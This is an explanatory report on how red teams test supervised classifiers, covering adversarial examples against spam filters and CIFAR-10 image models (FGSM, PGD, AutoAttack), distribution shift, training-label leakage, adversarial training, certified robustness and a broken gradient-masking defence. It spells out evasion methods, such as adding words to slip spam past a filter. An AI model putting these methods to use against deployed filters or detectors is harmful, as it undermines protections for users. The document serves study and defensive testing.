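# How Red Teams Test Supervised Classifiers: Adversarial Examples, Distribution Shift and Leakage of Training Labels

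## What a red team tests in a supervised classifier

A supervised classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", a program "malicious" or "harmless", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. An algorithm fits the model to examples already labelled with the right class, and the model then classifies inputs that have no label. Chatbots and other generative systems get more attention, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), reports that predictive models, which include classifiers, still accounted for most industrial uses of AI.

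A red team is a group of people who test a system by acting as attackers, with the owner's permission. They look for three weaknesses in a classifier. Small deliberate changes to an input can cause the classifier to assign it to the wrong class. Accuracy can fall when inputs stop resembling the training data. The trained model can also reveal information about the records it was trained on. A classifier may have all three weaknesses and still do well on an ordinary accuracy test because of how training works.

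### A spam filter with two features

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) is a public collection of 4,601 emails, each reduced to 57 numbers called features. Forty-eight features give the percentage of words in the email that match a particular word, such as "free" or "meeting". Six give the percentage of characters that match a particular character, such as "!" or "$", and three measure runs of capital letters. Each email also has a label, the correct answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate.

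A filter with only two of these features is enough to show the mechanics. Let f be the percentage of words that are "free" and g the percentage that are "george". The filter computes

z = 2f − 3g − 1, and then p = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The weights 2, −3 and −1 are invented for illustration. The result p, between 0 and 1, is the confidence score, the filter's estimate of the probability that the email is spam. If the filter flags everything with p above 0.5, the line 2f − 3g = 1 is the decision boundary, which separates flagged emails from the rest. A 1,000-word advertisement with 15 uses of "free" and none of "george" has f = 1.5 and g = 0, which gives z = 2 and p = 0.88, so the filter flags it.

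Training finds the weights by reducing the loss, a measure of error. For this kind of model, the loss is −ln p when the email is spam and −ln(1 − p) when it is legitimate. The advertisement's loss is 0.13 if its label is "spam" and 2.13 if its label is "legitimate", so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident right answer lowers it. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. For this model, the slope for a feature's weight is (p − y) times the feature, where y is the label. The advertisement is labelled 1, so the slope on the "free" weight is −0.12 × 1.5 = −0.18. Because the slope is negative, a slightly larger weight would lower the loss, so the algorithm raises the weight a little. It repeats this over all the examples until the average loss stops falling.

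An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and vary the email. The slopes are now (p − y) times the weights, which gives −0.24 for "free" and +0.36 for "george", so adding "george" raises the loss faster than removing "free" does. If the spammer swaps seven neutral words for "george", z drops to −0.1 and p to 0.48, and the advertisement goes through. Replacing "free" with neutral words would have taken ten swaps. The altered email is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier misclassifies it, even though its true class is the same. Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrations against linear spam filters like this one to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found that following the gradient also works on neural networks.

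### What the test set leaves out

The developers of a classifier keep some labelled examples out of training and measure accuracy on those, because a model that had merely memorised its training examples would look perfect if tested on them. When the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, high accuracy doesn't mean the model will work on data from elsewhere. The legitimate emails in Spambase came from work and personal mail in which the name "george" and the telephone area code 650 happened to be signs of legitimate mail (one of the dataset's four creators is George Forman). If the developers split the 4,601 emails at random, "george" helps as much on the test set as on the training set, but it may not help at all on another office's mail. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns of this and advises anyone who wants a general-purpose filter either to hide such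 indicators or to collect legitimate mail much more widely.

In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) formalise the assumption that training data, test data and the data the classifier receives in use are all drawn from one unknown probability distribution D. Training minimises the average loss on the sample as a stand-in for the expected loss over D, and test accuracy estimates how well that worked. They argue that most attacks break this assumption by changing D, during training or afterwards.

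Because the guarantee concerns only an average, a classifier can be wrong about nearly every rare input without much effect on its accuracy. It could even score 100% while misclassifying everything in regions where D has zero probability. An attacker can deliberately choose inputs from those regions, which a random sample would almost never include.

### Counting the errors

Accuracy also counts two kinds of mistake equally, though they have very different consequences. The table gives invented counts for a spam filter on 1,000 test emails, chosen to match the error rate of about 7% that the UCI Machine Learning Repository reports as typical for Spambase.

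| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Legitimate | 30 | 570 | 600 |

The true positive rate is the share of spam the filter flags, 360 / 400 = 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail it flags, 30 / 600 = 5%. Both depend on the threshold. A user who must not lose any legitimate mail can raise the threshold, but the filter will then let more spam through. On Spambase, a filter with no false positives misses 20–25% of the spam.

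To compare models without choosing a threshold, testers compute both rates at every threshold and plot one against the other. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. According to a Google course page, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen spam email gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

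AUC can make a model look better than it is when one class is rare. Suppose the filter in the table moves to a mailbox where only 100 of 10,000 emails are spam. With the same error rates, it catches 90 of them but also flags 495 legitimate emails. Its AUC can be unchanged even though about 85% of its alarms are false. For such data, Google recommends the precision-recall curve, which tracks the share of alarms that are correct.

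### The attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge

The number of errors an attacker can cause depends on the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A threat model specifies all three, and a test result has no clear meaning without one.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system. An integrity violation makes the model produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. They also list six attacker capabilities. The two that matter most for testing a finished classifier are control over its inputs and query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs.

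Evasion is an integrity violation in which the attacker changes the input and leaves the model alone, as a spammer does by adding "george" to a message. The change must usually stay within a perturbation budget, r, which is the largest change that the threat model permits. Without a budget, the attacker could replace the spam with a real letter, which the filter would be right to let through. In other fields, the limit depends more on function than on size. An altered piece of malware still has to run, and Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks carried over from images to security data tend to produce examples that could not exist.

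Privacy attacks extract information from the model. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a training record and recovers a sensitive part that they don't know. When that unknown part is the label, the attack is label inference. The NIST taxonomy has no separate entry for label inference, and attribute inference is the nearest term. Poisoning differs from these attacks because it alters the training data.

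The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design, its parameters and, in the NIST definition, its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and knows little or nothing else. Anything in between is gray-box. Papernot and colleagues used "white-box" more broadly, for any attack in which the attacker had *some* information about the model or its data, so an older "white-box" result may involve a weaker attacker than the term now implies.

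Black-box access varies. Some services return the full confidence score, so an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching the score move. Others return only the verdict, which makes the search harder but still possible. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the results on the real target.

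Few real attackers have white-box access, but red teams use it because it comes closest to the worst case and because a defence that depends on keeping its workings secret may not last. A white-box failure proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider would find it. Passing a black-box test shows only that the classifier withstood a particular attacker with a particular number of queries, and another attacker might still succeed.

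### Failures that need no attacker

When a filter fails because it has moved to a different office, no adversary is involved. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. They do not name distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, but the exclusion covers it. Shift by itself is therefore not an attack in the NIST sense and does not appear among the goals and capabilities above.

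Red teams have good reason to test for distribution shift, because an attacker can look for unfamiliar inputs or cause them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case involving a commercial image classifier that detects phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring the images, without computing any gradients. In another case, US prosecutors described a man who got false driving licences past a face recognition service by wearing wigs. Cropping, blur and changed hair also occur innocently, so a test on naturally degraded or unfamiliar images covers some of what real attackers do. It doesn't cover everything, because it measures average performance over the new inputs, while an attacker picks the inputs that the classifier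 handles worst.

Red teaming, as the NIST glossary defines it, can include this work. The glossary describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, "including unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", and does not require anyone to provoke those behaviors.

### Two meanings of "label leakage"

The phrase "label leakage" has two unrelated uses, and they call for opposite tests.

In the privacy literature, training-label leakage means that a trained model reveals private labels. Suppose the label records whether a person clicked on an advertisement for a debt adviser. Someone who knows the person's other details and can query the model may be able to work out whether the person clicked. Some of that would be possible anyway, because people in debt click on such advertisements more often and any competent model would predict this. Leakage is only what the model reveals about individual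 training labels beyond what could be predicted without training on them. A test therefore needs a baseline, such as the guesses of a similar model trained without that person's record. High accuracy is not evidence that a model leaks little. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Feldman that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

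Among people who build models, "label leakage" more often refers to a feature that gives away the answer. If the emails in a spam dataset kept a column recording which folder the user had moved them to, a filter could read the label from that column, score almost perfectly in testing and fail on new mail, which nobody has sorted yet. The word "george" in Spambase is a milder form of this mistake. Such a feature inflates the test score but doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, and the remedy is to remove it. From here on, this report uses "label leakage" only in the privacy sense.

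### Three questions and their numbers

A red team can test whether an attacker who may change an input by at most r can make the classifier get it wrong. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack has searched for the most damaging changes within that limit. The result applies only to one value of r and one threat model, and it can only overestimate robustness, since a better attack might break inputs that this one could not.

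To test a classifier under distribution shift, a red team checks how much worse it does on data unlike its training data. The testers compare its accuracy or AUC on the original test set with the same measure on the new data. The difference is specific to the new data they collected, so no single figure covers every kind of shift.

Red teams test how much the model reveals about the records and labels it was trained on by comparing an attack's success with guessing. For membership inference, they report true and false positive rates, where a positive means the attacker classified a record as part of the training data. For labels, they report how many more the attacker recovers than guessing would. A weak attack understates the leak, so a low figure shows only that this attack found little.

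## An image classifier attacked with small pixel changes

The most common test of robust accuracy uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. An image file stores these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because classifiers usually work with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

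The rest of the threat model favours the attacker, who has white-box access and succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, so labelling a cat as a dog counts the same as labelling it as a truck. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covers four combinations of dataset and budget, and 98 of them belonged to the combination described here.

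### Measuring the size of a change

The 8/255 budget uses the maximum-change distance, written ℓ∞, which is the largest absolute change to any of the 3,072 values. The main alternative is Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits the total amount of change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values.

A classifier can do well under one measure and badly under the other because the two allow different attacks. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, the maximum change is 8/255 (about 0.031) and the Euclidean distance is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. That exceeds the usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10, which is 0.5. But the Euclidean budget allows an attacker to move a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the maximum-change budget allows.

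Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. An image x with true class y counts as correct only if the classifier outputs y for x + δ for every change δ within the budget, however unlikely that change is to happen by accident. Each of a photograph's 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings (the original, eight above and eight below), so the photograph has up to 17^3,072 permitted variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, so an attack has to search for one that the classifier gets wrong.

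### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the search so often succeeds. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "horse" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and a certain photograph of a horse scores 0.9. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them push it the same way, and the total is

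3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

The score drops from 0.9 to −0.06, and the classifier no longer outputs "horse".

Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.017. When the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of 3,072 rather than with 3,072 itself. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker who changes each pixel no more than the grain does.

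In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out that the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the maximum change to each input stays the same. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change in pixel values, but the digits are still easy to read.

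A neural network has no single weight for each input, but it does have a gradient. For any given image, the attacker can compute how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, just as the spammer did with the word "george". The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the direction of each slope and moves every value by the full budget:

x′ = x + r · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

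Here r is the budget, which most papers call ε. The method needs one gradient calculation per image. It finds the most damaging change exactly for a linear model, but only approximates it for a neural network, because it assumes the gradient stays the same across the whole budget. The approximation still made one network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 0.1, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong answers.

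### Projected gradient descent

The slopes of a real network change as the image changes, so an attacker does better by taking small steps and recalculating the slopes after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this version, called projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows.

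1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step, such as 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than 8/255 from its original, move it back to that limit. Do the same for any value below 0 or above 1. This is the "projection".
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

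Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained to resist small pixel changes. It classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under twenty. A tester who used only the first attack would have overstated the network's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

PGD might also stop at a poor solution, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly equal height. Mądry's group conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher ones. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network, but much less well for other people's networks.

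### Why a fixed set of attacks replaced hand-tuned ones

Until about 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves, with PGD or a weaker attack, and chose the step size and number of rounds. A poor choice made the defence look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines could get this wrong. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks whose settings are the same for every model.

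The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of twice the budget, to explore widely. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. It also halves the step if the best loss has stopped improving.

The second attack uses the same search but replaces the ordinary loss. When a network gives the right class a probability extremely close to 1, the slopes of that loss become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which changes none of the network's decisions and makes it no more robust. The replacement divides the gap between the score of the right class and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores,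 so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. On one network with an ordinary accuracy of 81.3%, the first attack left 79.7% of images correctly classified and the second left 41.2%. The network's apparent robustness to the first attack is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction an attack should follow but doesn't remove the errors.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that move the network's scores closer to a misclassification, and stops after 5,000 queries. (The malware case covers attacks by repeated queries in more detail.) An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail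 on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involved no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its creators had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD with 200 rounds each, which takes far more computation. No single attack in AutoAttack would have been enough. On its worst model, the first attack left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did, and the largest such gap for Square Attack was 70 points.

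RobustBench's software guide compares two attacks on a defended model, using only 50 images. The model classifies 58% of them correctly under ordinary PGD and 54% under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, run on its own.

A fixed test also has a drawback, since designers know in advance which attacks their defence will face. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench lists a model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has shown for that model, and the two sometimes differ. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, adds an operation to a trained network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure on the leaderboard, but an attack designed around the added operation lowers this to 73.10%. The network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain disappears.

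AutoAttack at 8/255 is still the usual test in new work. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used it to compare network components in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

### Training on attacked images

The defence that has best survived these tests is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the *worst permitted version* of each training image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

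minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum, over changes δ within the budget, of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats with the next batch. The attack has to start again each time because the network has changed. Calculus justifies this procedure under idealised conditions, because the slope of the loss at the worst-case image also shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

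Their experiments also showed two ways adversarial training can fail. When they trained with the fast gradient sign method at larger budgets, the network learned to resist that attack but not PGD. When they trained a network that was too small against PGD, it ended up assigning every image the same class. A boundary that leaves room around every training example is more complicated than one that merely separates the examples, and a small network can't represent it.

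Adversarial training that attacks each image with ten steps takes about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so its error rate on them was more than two and a half times as high.

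Papers on defences often omit this comparison, which Bunzel's study supplies. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models had a mean accuracy of 87.5% on ordinary images. On average they were 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points below the best undefended classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Many of the matches were approximate because no one had published a figure for the exact design, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the result much, since the gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap to a matched network was 17.5 points, or 14.0 with exact matches only.

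An owner who expects few attacks may reasonably reject that tradeoff. Adversarial training can also affect what an attacker can learn from a model about its training data, which the clinical case covers.

### The best model, and people

A network from Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 paper ranks first in RobustBench's table for this test. Bunzel took 98 models from the same table, none of them from after 2024.

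| | Ordinary images | After AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading network, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| People, on images made to fool the leading network | not comparable | about 90% |

The undefended network classifies nearly 95% of ordinary images correctly but none of the attacked ones, so accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to robustness. The leading network is only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images, but the comparison favors it because it is much larger and had hundreds of millions of computer-generated images added to its training data. Even with these advantages, it is almost six points less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended classifier.

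The 90% figure for human accuracy rests partly on an assumption. The leading network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack had altered them. Three members of the research team labelled these images, first in their altered form and then in the original. Their accuracy was on average 25 points lower on the altered versions, and each person's fell by at least 21 points. Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at 90% by assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images perfectly. On the 2,629 altered images alone, average human accuracy works out at about 64%.

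Part of the explanation is that some of the altered images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the raters (the three people and the language model GPT-4) could recognise the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If a network classifies such an image as a deer when its label is "horse", it has arguably made no error. Removing the invalid images raises the leading network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

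Three raters from the same laboratory are a very small sample, and the comparison is uneven because the attack used the network's gradients, not those of a human visual system. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the figures don't show how well people would do on images designed to fool humans. Still, the result makes 100% a poor target for this test. The gap between the best network and people is about 17 points with or without the invalid images.

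Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close that gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated. The curves levelled off near 90% robust accuracy, close to the human estimate. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and better training methods would change it. But it fits the slowing gains on the leaderboard, where the best score rose from 44% for the 2017 network to about 66% in 2020 and 74% in 2024.

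### A guarantee from the other side

An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A lower limit comes from certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer for a given image.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one from almost any classifier. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all, and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the top class to a share p₁ of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p₂, then the combined answer cannot change for any alteration with a Euclidean length below

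R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers consistent with those shares. When the attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies cross into the region of another class. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even then, the top class's share of the votes falls from 90% to 50% only when the shift reaches 0.64, so the class keeps its majority under any smaller shift. The formula needs no information about the classifier's inner workings. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

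The tester cannot classify every possible noisy copy, so they estimate the shares from a sample and use cautious bounds. The certificate then holds with a very high probability that the tester chooses in advance. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes more computation to run and is less accurate than an undefended one because it has to recognise noisy images.

Cohen and colleagues also tested ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and certified 49% of test images against any change of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The same smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. The certified share was 37% at a length of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each, while an 8/255 budget allows that alteration to all of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution. The certificates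 therefore cover only a tiny part of the changes an 8/255 budget would allow.

For the 8/255 test, RobustBench lists one older network designed so that its robustness could be proved. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%. The true figure must lie between those two figures, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

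### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small pixel changes because they behave too much like linear models. Researchers had first suspected the opposite, that networks were too irregular, with pockets of error scattered among the right answers. Designers favour components that respond almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but in a linear model small changes add up, as they did in the horse example. The success of a one-step attack that assumes linearity is good evidence for this explanation, as is the failure of random noise as a remedy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast-gradient examples, about the same as with no special training. Training on adversarial examples cut the error to 18%.

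Linearity doesn't account for everything. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, the most damaging changes were less and less related to the initial slope, and their 20-step attack beat the one-step attack by ten points. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives weight to such delicate patterns, only how small changes to them can add up.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class, in the test set as well as the training set. A network learns to use any pattern that helps predict the label, including these, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that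 class. To a person, almost every new label was wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. It could only have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had introduced, so those patterns must carry real information about the classes.

This second account helps explain two other findings. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design, as it would if both had learned the same fragile patterns from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed this to different networks coming to resemble the same linear model. And if fragile patterns help on ordinary images, a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy, as the defended CIFAR-10 models do. On handwritten digits, however, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training slightly reduced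 the error rate on ordinary images, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

The two explanations are compatible. A network could learn fragile patterns because they predict the label, and be easy to attack because its response to them is nearly linear. The explanation based on predictive patterns is more awkward for a red team. If fragile patterns help predict the label, collecting more data from the same source and training to a higher ordinary accuracy does not train a network to stop using them.

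### Attackers without a pixel budget

The main objection to this line of work is that real attackers don't keep to 8/255. The phishing gangs described earlier cropped and blurred their images. The budget is also both too narrow and too wide as a definition of "looks the same to a person". Shifting a photograph sideways by two pixels can change many of its values by far more than 8 steps, so the budget rules it out, even though the subject clearly stays the same. Yet the budget permits the changes that turned some of Bartoldson and colleagues' horses into something else.

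Real attackers also tend to know less about the network they are attacking. Mądry and colleagues' defended network classified 45.8% of images correctly when the attacker could compute its gradients. When the attacker instead prepared the images on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, the defended network classified 86.0% correctly, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images. An outsider who can query the real network repeatedly would do better than an attacker relying on such a copy, but 45.8% is still a poor estimate of the network's accuracy against most outsiders.

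The usual reply is that this is the easy case, because the images are tiny, the rules are exact, and researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade. If a classifier fails here, there is little reason to trust it against an attacker with more freedom. Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues take the lack of a strong defence for such a simple dataset as a sign that protecting much larger models may be impractical.

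The reply is sound when the attacker with more freedom can also make the small changes. Extra options can only help the attacker, so robust accuracy against the larger set of changes can't be higher than against the small changes alone. Someone who uploads an image file to a content filter can make the small changes, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control every pixel that a passing camera records. A network with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 might therefore be quite hard to fool with a sticker.

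A good robustness score against one kind of change carries over poorly to other kinds. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper describing a tool for automated robustness tests, applied several distance measures to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and claims that this exposed worst-case failures that a single measure had missed. A network trained against pixel changes of 8/255 has learned to resist only those changes, so a red team that expects rotated, cropped or repainted images has to test for them separately.

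## An image defence that passed its authors' tests and then failed

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, so it can miss a weakness specific to one defence. Attacks tailored to each defence lowered robust accuracy by about two points for MeanSparse and about fifty points for another defence from 2024.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described an image classifier that withstood AutoAttack about as well as the best models on RobustBench, without adversarial training. Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) attacked it with a method built only for that defence, and most of its robustness disappeared (*Gradient Masking All-at-Once*).

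### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their idea from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and so see many slightly different views of an object. Their defence shrinks each 32-by-32 photograph to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges the small versions again, and processes all four versions together, whereas an ordinary classifier processes only one. Their classifier also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Because these changes are random, the same photograph can get different scores on different runs.

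The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers, which process an image in stages. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small classifier to each layer. When they altered a photograph so that the final layer misclassified it, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still favoured the right class. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be harder than fooling only the last.

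The defence still has to combine the layers' scores into one answer. If it uses an ordinary average, an attacker can concentrate on one layer and push its score high enough to outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead use CrossMax, which borrows an idea from auctions in which the second-highest bid sets the price. The table applies CrossMax to invented scores for a photograph of a dog, where an attacker has fooled layer C.

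| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 2 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary average | 3 | 7.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all the scores in that layer. Layer A's scores become 0 and −4, B's become 0 and −2, and C's become −20 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing in this example because both highest scores are already 0. Finally, it takes the middle value for each class. The dog wins by 0 to −2, although an ordinary average would choose the car. When CrossMax combines the layers of a single network, it takes the third-highest value instead of the middle one, but the principle is the same.

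### The first results

The strongest version, which combined three such networks, had a reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The best CIFAR-100 model on the leaderboard at the time scored 42.67%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defence with the AutoAttack variant designed for classifiers with random components, which was the right choice among the standard tests.

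The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 photographs, of which the defence classified 92 correctly. A sample that small has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the model's claimed third place on the leaderboard was uncertain even if the attack was as strong as possible.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered whether their defence might have weaknesses that their tests had missed, and gave two reasons to think it didn't. One was how the attacks looked. Changes that fool an ordinary network look like noise, but when the two researchers attacked their own network and allowed large changes to the image, a pear became two apples and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. Gradients that produce such recognisable objects seem to contain real information about them.

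Their other reason came from an experiment in which they removed parts of CrossMax. When they replaced the final selection step with an ordinary average, the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-100 model fell from 58% to 39%. They argued that accuracy would have fallen much further if the selection step had merely been confusing the attack.

Neither argument is conclusive. A gradient can be accurate enough for drawing an apple with large changes but too noisy for finding the best change of 8/255. The experiment removed the selection step but kept the random noise, so the noise may have weakened the attack on both versions.

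### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking leaves a classifier vulnerable to the same image changes, so an attacker who finds them another way can still fool it. Designers often mask gradients by accident.

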